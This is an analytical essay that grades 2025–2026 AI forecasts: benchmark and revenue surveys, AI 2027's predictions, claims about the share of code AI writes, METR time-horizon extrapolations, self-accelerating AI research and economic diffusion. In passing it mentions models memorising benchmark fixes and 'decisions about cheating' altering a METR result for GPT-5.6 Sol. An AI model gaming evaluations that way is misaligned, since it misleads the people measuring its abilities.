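The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because it estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10% and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit weakens both points, because the faulty tasks put the practical ceiling near 84% and models had memorised some of the fixes. The median forecast of 88% was therefore probably higher than a model could score without memorised fixes.

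The revenue forecast missed by the most. The survey gave a starting level of $4.7 billion, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined run rate of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting level. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

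AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judges that survey respondents as a group were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. One respondent, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The usual complaint is the opposite, that forecasters underrate AI's scores and overrate its practical value. The AI Futures Project also introduces a new survey, which can't be graded until the year is over.

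*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a broader group, including AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of general forecasting). In the institute's June 2026 update, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is too early to check those dates, but in another 2026 report the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Digest's optimists may therefore have predicted test scores better than this more representative panel.

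### What *AI 2027* expected of agents

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants for tasks such as ordering food, but that few people would use them regularly. It also predicted that specialised coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams and sometimes save hours or days of work. The agents would be impressive but unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

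This described the year well. ChatGPT agent's launch showed it booking a trip, but the product didn't catch on widely, while Claude Code grew quickly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concedes that people didn't give coding agents much work through Slack or Teams, and that the agents may have been slightly more reliable than the scenario implied.

For predictions with numbers, the group calculated a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as predicted. It estimated an overall pace of about 65%, though the figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category.

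SWE-bench Verified was one of the worst misses. *AI 2027* expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5. For METR's 80% time horizon, the group gives two grades because its original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected one. The 66% grade is the fairer test of what the group told its readers in 2025, while the 104% grade is more relevant to whether its underlying model was sound.

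The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research got a far lower grade, 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a reply from the *AI 2027* side attributes this mostly to a lower starting estimate, as the group had come to believe that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had thought at the time.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that had missed, so some of the increase may come from this change. The group is also grading its own forecasts, though it publishes its calculations.

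The scenario's figures for 2026 repeat the pattern of the previous year. The scenario predicted a run rate of $55 billion for the leading company, well below Anthropic's estimated $80 billion. But it predicted a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and Anthropic went public in November at around $1.5 trillion.

### The share of code that AI writes

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would write 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

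If he meant all code everywhere, he was clearly wrong. Six weeks after the event, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that engineers had accepted AI suggestions in well over 30% of the code they checked in. That is a looser measure than the share of code written by agents, and it was still far below 90%. In the autumn, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but the study by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues found a similar share, 29%, for Python functions in the US.

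A more generous reading of Amodei's prediction covers only Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tested this reading in October, after Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When his interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90% of all code there, he said it did on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood estimated, partly from conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful line, including single-use scripts, would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90%.

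Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. So even at the company that made the forecast, the published share was not clearly at 90% eight months after the deadline. Some individuals had gone further. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for over two months. But people who build coding agents are likely to use them for more of their work than anyone else.

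Redwood interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, leaving 35% for the miss that occurred. Forecasters can compare predictions by the logarithm of the probability each gave to the outcome. By that measure, someone who had put 80% on a miss would have beaten Amodei by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, which is a modest penalty for one forecast. Redwood was more concerned that Amodei had claimed success without clearly correcting the record.

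**A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed.** If people did the same work as before and AI wrote 90% of it without using any human time, each person could produce ten times as much. In practice, people must still plan and review, and they ask AI for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Redwood guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as fast.

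These measures differ widely in Anthropic's newer figures. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

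### Claude Code's share of public commits

In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (2026), O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4% and expected it to pass 20% by the end of the year. For that to happen, the share would have to double about every 20 weeks.

Their forecast looked cautious at the time. In AI Focus' counts, the share rose from 0.65% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026, doubling about every 8.6 weeks. At that rate it would have reached 20% in late July, but also an impossible 127% by 31 December. A logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches 100%, fits the same two points and gives 20% in early August and 59% at the end of the year.

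The latest counts are far below that. Amplifying's two conflicting figures for the autumn equal about 7% and 20% of all public commits in March. If the total has since grown by 50%, the shares fall to about 4% and 13%. Even the higher count reaches 20% only if total commits have barely grown since March.

The forecast will probably fail, although a few weeks remain and these counts leave out commits without Claude Code's signature. The forecast was also about "all daily commits", while the 4% figure covered only public ones, and nobody outside GitHub can check the private ones. At the end of November, 17.5% of new public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, but this doesn't establish its share of commits, because one pull request can contain dozens of them.

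### Extending the time horizon to the end of 2027

METR's time horizon lends itself to extrapolation because it has grown roughly exponentially for years. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in early May 2026 and doubles every *d* months. After *m* months it is

$$h = 3.1 \times 2^{m/d}$$

The end of 2027 is 19.8 months after that starting point. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double 4.9 times by then and reach about 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it will double 2.8 times and reach about 22 hours, or just under three working days. An agent with the 96-hour horizon could usually finish a small project, while one with the 22-hour horizon would need someone to divide the same project into several parts and check each one.

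Anthropic expects that, if the four-month trend holds, AI systems could at some point in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. It writes of tasks that models complete "reliably", but one of its examples, the 12-hour value for Claude Opus 4.6, is a 50% horizon, so its forecast allows for the model failing half the time. The 96-hour figure is based on a stricter standard.

*AI 2027* implies a much steeper path. A central version of its forecasting model gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To reach that from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would be about 12 hours at the end of 2026 and would not reach 120 hours until February 2028. The model was on schedule at the end of 2025 because the steep part of its curve came later.

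Several things could make measured progress fall below the current trends. The AI Futures Project expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Recent gains may also owe a lot to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which companies can't repeat indefinitely. Anthropic mentions shortages of chips and electricity, and that more computing power and data might not produce good judgement. Safety pauses could also delay the models that outsiders can test.

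The horizon could also grow faster than either line if AI made research much quicker, or if longer tasks stopped requiring new skills. An agent that can plan, keep notes and correct its mistakes over a month may be nearly able to do so over a year, in which case a small improvement in the model could raise the horizon steeply. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to fully automated coding.

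METR's current tests couldn't distinguish the two lines. The lines are at about 10 and 6 hours in early December 2026, and the gap grows to a factor of two in February 2027 and 4.4 by the end of 2027. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of 4.3, and METR's longest tasks take at most 30 hours. Decisions about cheating can also change a result by more than the gap between the lines, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

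A new set of tasks could do better. If METR wanted 30 tasks of about 100 hours each, and paid two people $100 an hour to be timed on every task, the human times alone would cost $600,000. Each person would need two and a half working weeks per task. A laboratory could afford that, but the tasks would also have to be sound. If 10% of them were broken, a model would need to solve 89% of the others to score 80% overall. The tasks might also not stay useful for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach the top of tests within months, although the designers expected those tests to be challenging for years.

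### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The case for self-accelerating research starts with agents writing code and running experiments for the companies that build them. This helps the companies produce better models sooner, and those models do more of the next round of work. If each round shortens the next, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate the speed of progress.

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements. It tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the training code for a small AI model without breaking it. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks, as judged by Claude, rose by 50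 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

In another experiment, agents investigated how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The task was also nearly ideal for agents because it had a clear score to improve.

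Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest the next step. A judge model preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected for human mistakes, these figures are more useful for comparing models with each other, and they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

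The AI Futures Project turns such evidence into a date for the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The simplest version of the calculation starts with *u*₀, the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding. It assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every *d* months until the speed-up reaches *u*₁:

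$$\text{months} = d \cdot \log_2\frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, uses a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. These values give 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months from the group's summer update and end in spring 2028. But he also treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the current speed-up. With that value, the same formula gives more than 44 months, ending in 2030.

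The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Self-estimates can also be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The group replies that a constant bias wouldn't create a rising trend. That is fair, but staff who expect each model to be better may also become more generous in their estimates.

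The group also extrapolates from revenue and from time horizons, and all three methods give similar dates. It finds this agreement somewhat encouraging but admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a pause like OpenAI's in September would break that assumption rather than count as a failed forecast.

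The main counterargument is that coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes four times faster, the work as a whole becomes only 1.6 times faster. Researchers may then have to wait longer for computing power to run their experiments. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic has responded with an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

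METR's faster trend began around 2024, when Claude still wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code. AI's acceleration of its own development therefore can't have started the trend, though it may be helping to sustain it. A further speedup after early 2026, when agents were doing much more of the work, would be convincing evidence of self-acceleration, but METR's measurements became unreliable at just that time.

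The forecasters have responded to the record differently. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group had pushed its estimates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* would also lead to 2028. In the later update, a pace of 75% leads to mid-2027 and 60% to early 2028. Amodei has changed his view less. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the direction code took.

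The sceptical blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027. "Meaningfully" is vague enough that if agents make AI research 1.5 times faster by then, both the sceptics and their opponents could claim to have been right.

### Why diffusion may stay slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption, and diffusion. A better model can become available overnight, but a hospital or bank has to change its procedures, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to reorganise their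 buildings and work. On this view, faster research inside AI companies wouldn't remove most of the delay.

Much of the record outside software fits a forecast of gradual change. The share of US firms using AI rose by only four points in eight months, and the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit didn't rise in a year. Computer-use agents passed the human score on OSWorld but didn't become a common office tool. Even among programmers, agents increased commits far more than releases.

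Software developers are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Ninety per cent of those in JetBrains' survey used agents at least weekly, little more than a year after Claude Code's full release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their argument would lead us to expect this exception, because developers can often test the results, undo mistakes and adopt a tool without changing the rest of the company. They could also point out that weekly use doesn't show how much the work has changed. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that diffusion can be very fast in a large, well-paid occupation when the obstacles are low.

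The other difficulty is revenue, which Epoch AI notes may be a counterexample to Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Customer spending grew nearly fivefold in 2025, faster than an unusually optimistic group expected. This shows that many people found the products worth paying for. It is weaker evidence of diffusion across the economy, because a few heavy users can account for much of the spending, and Anthropic's business customers still pay little for uses other than coding.

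Two years of events can't disprove a forecast about decades, so checking it requires nearer-term markers. If the share of US firms using AI kept rising by four points every eight months from 22%, it would pass 50% after 56 months, in about 2031. Reaching that level by the end of 2028 would count against the forecast of slow diffusion, especially if profits and finished output also rose. Anthropic predicts major changes even if models stop improving, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. So far, McKinsey's profit figures and the measured gains in software releases show no effect close to that size.
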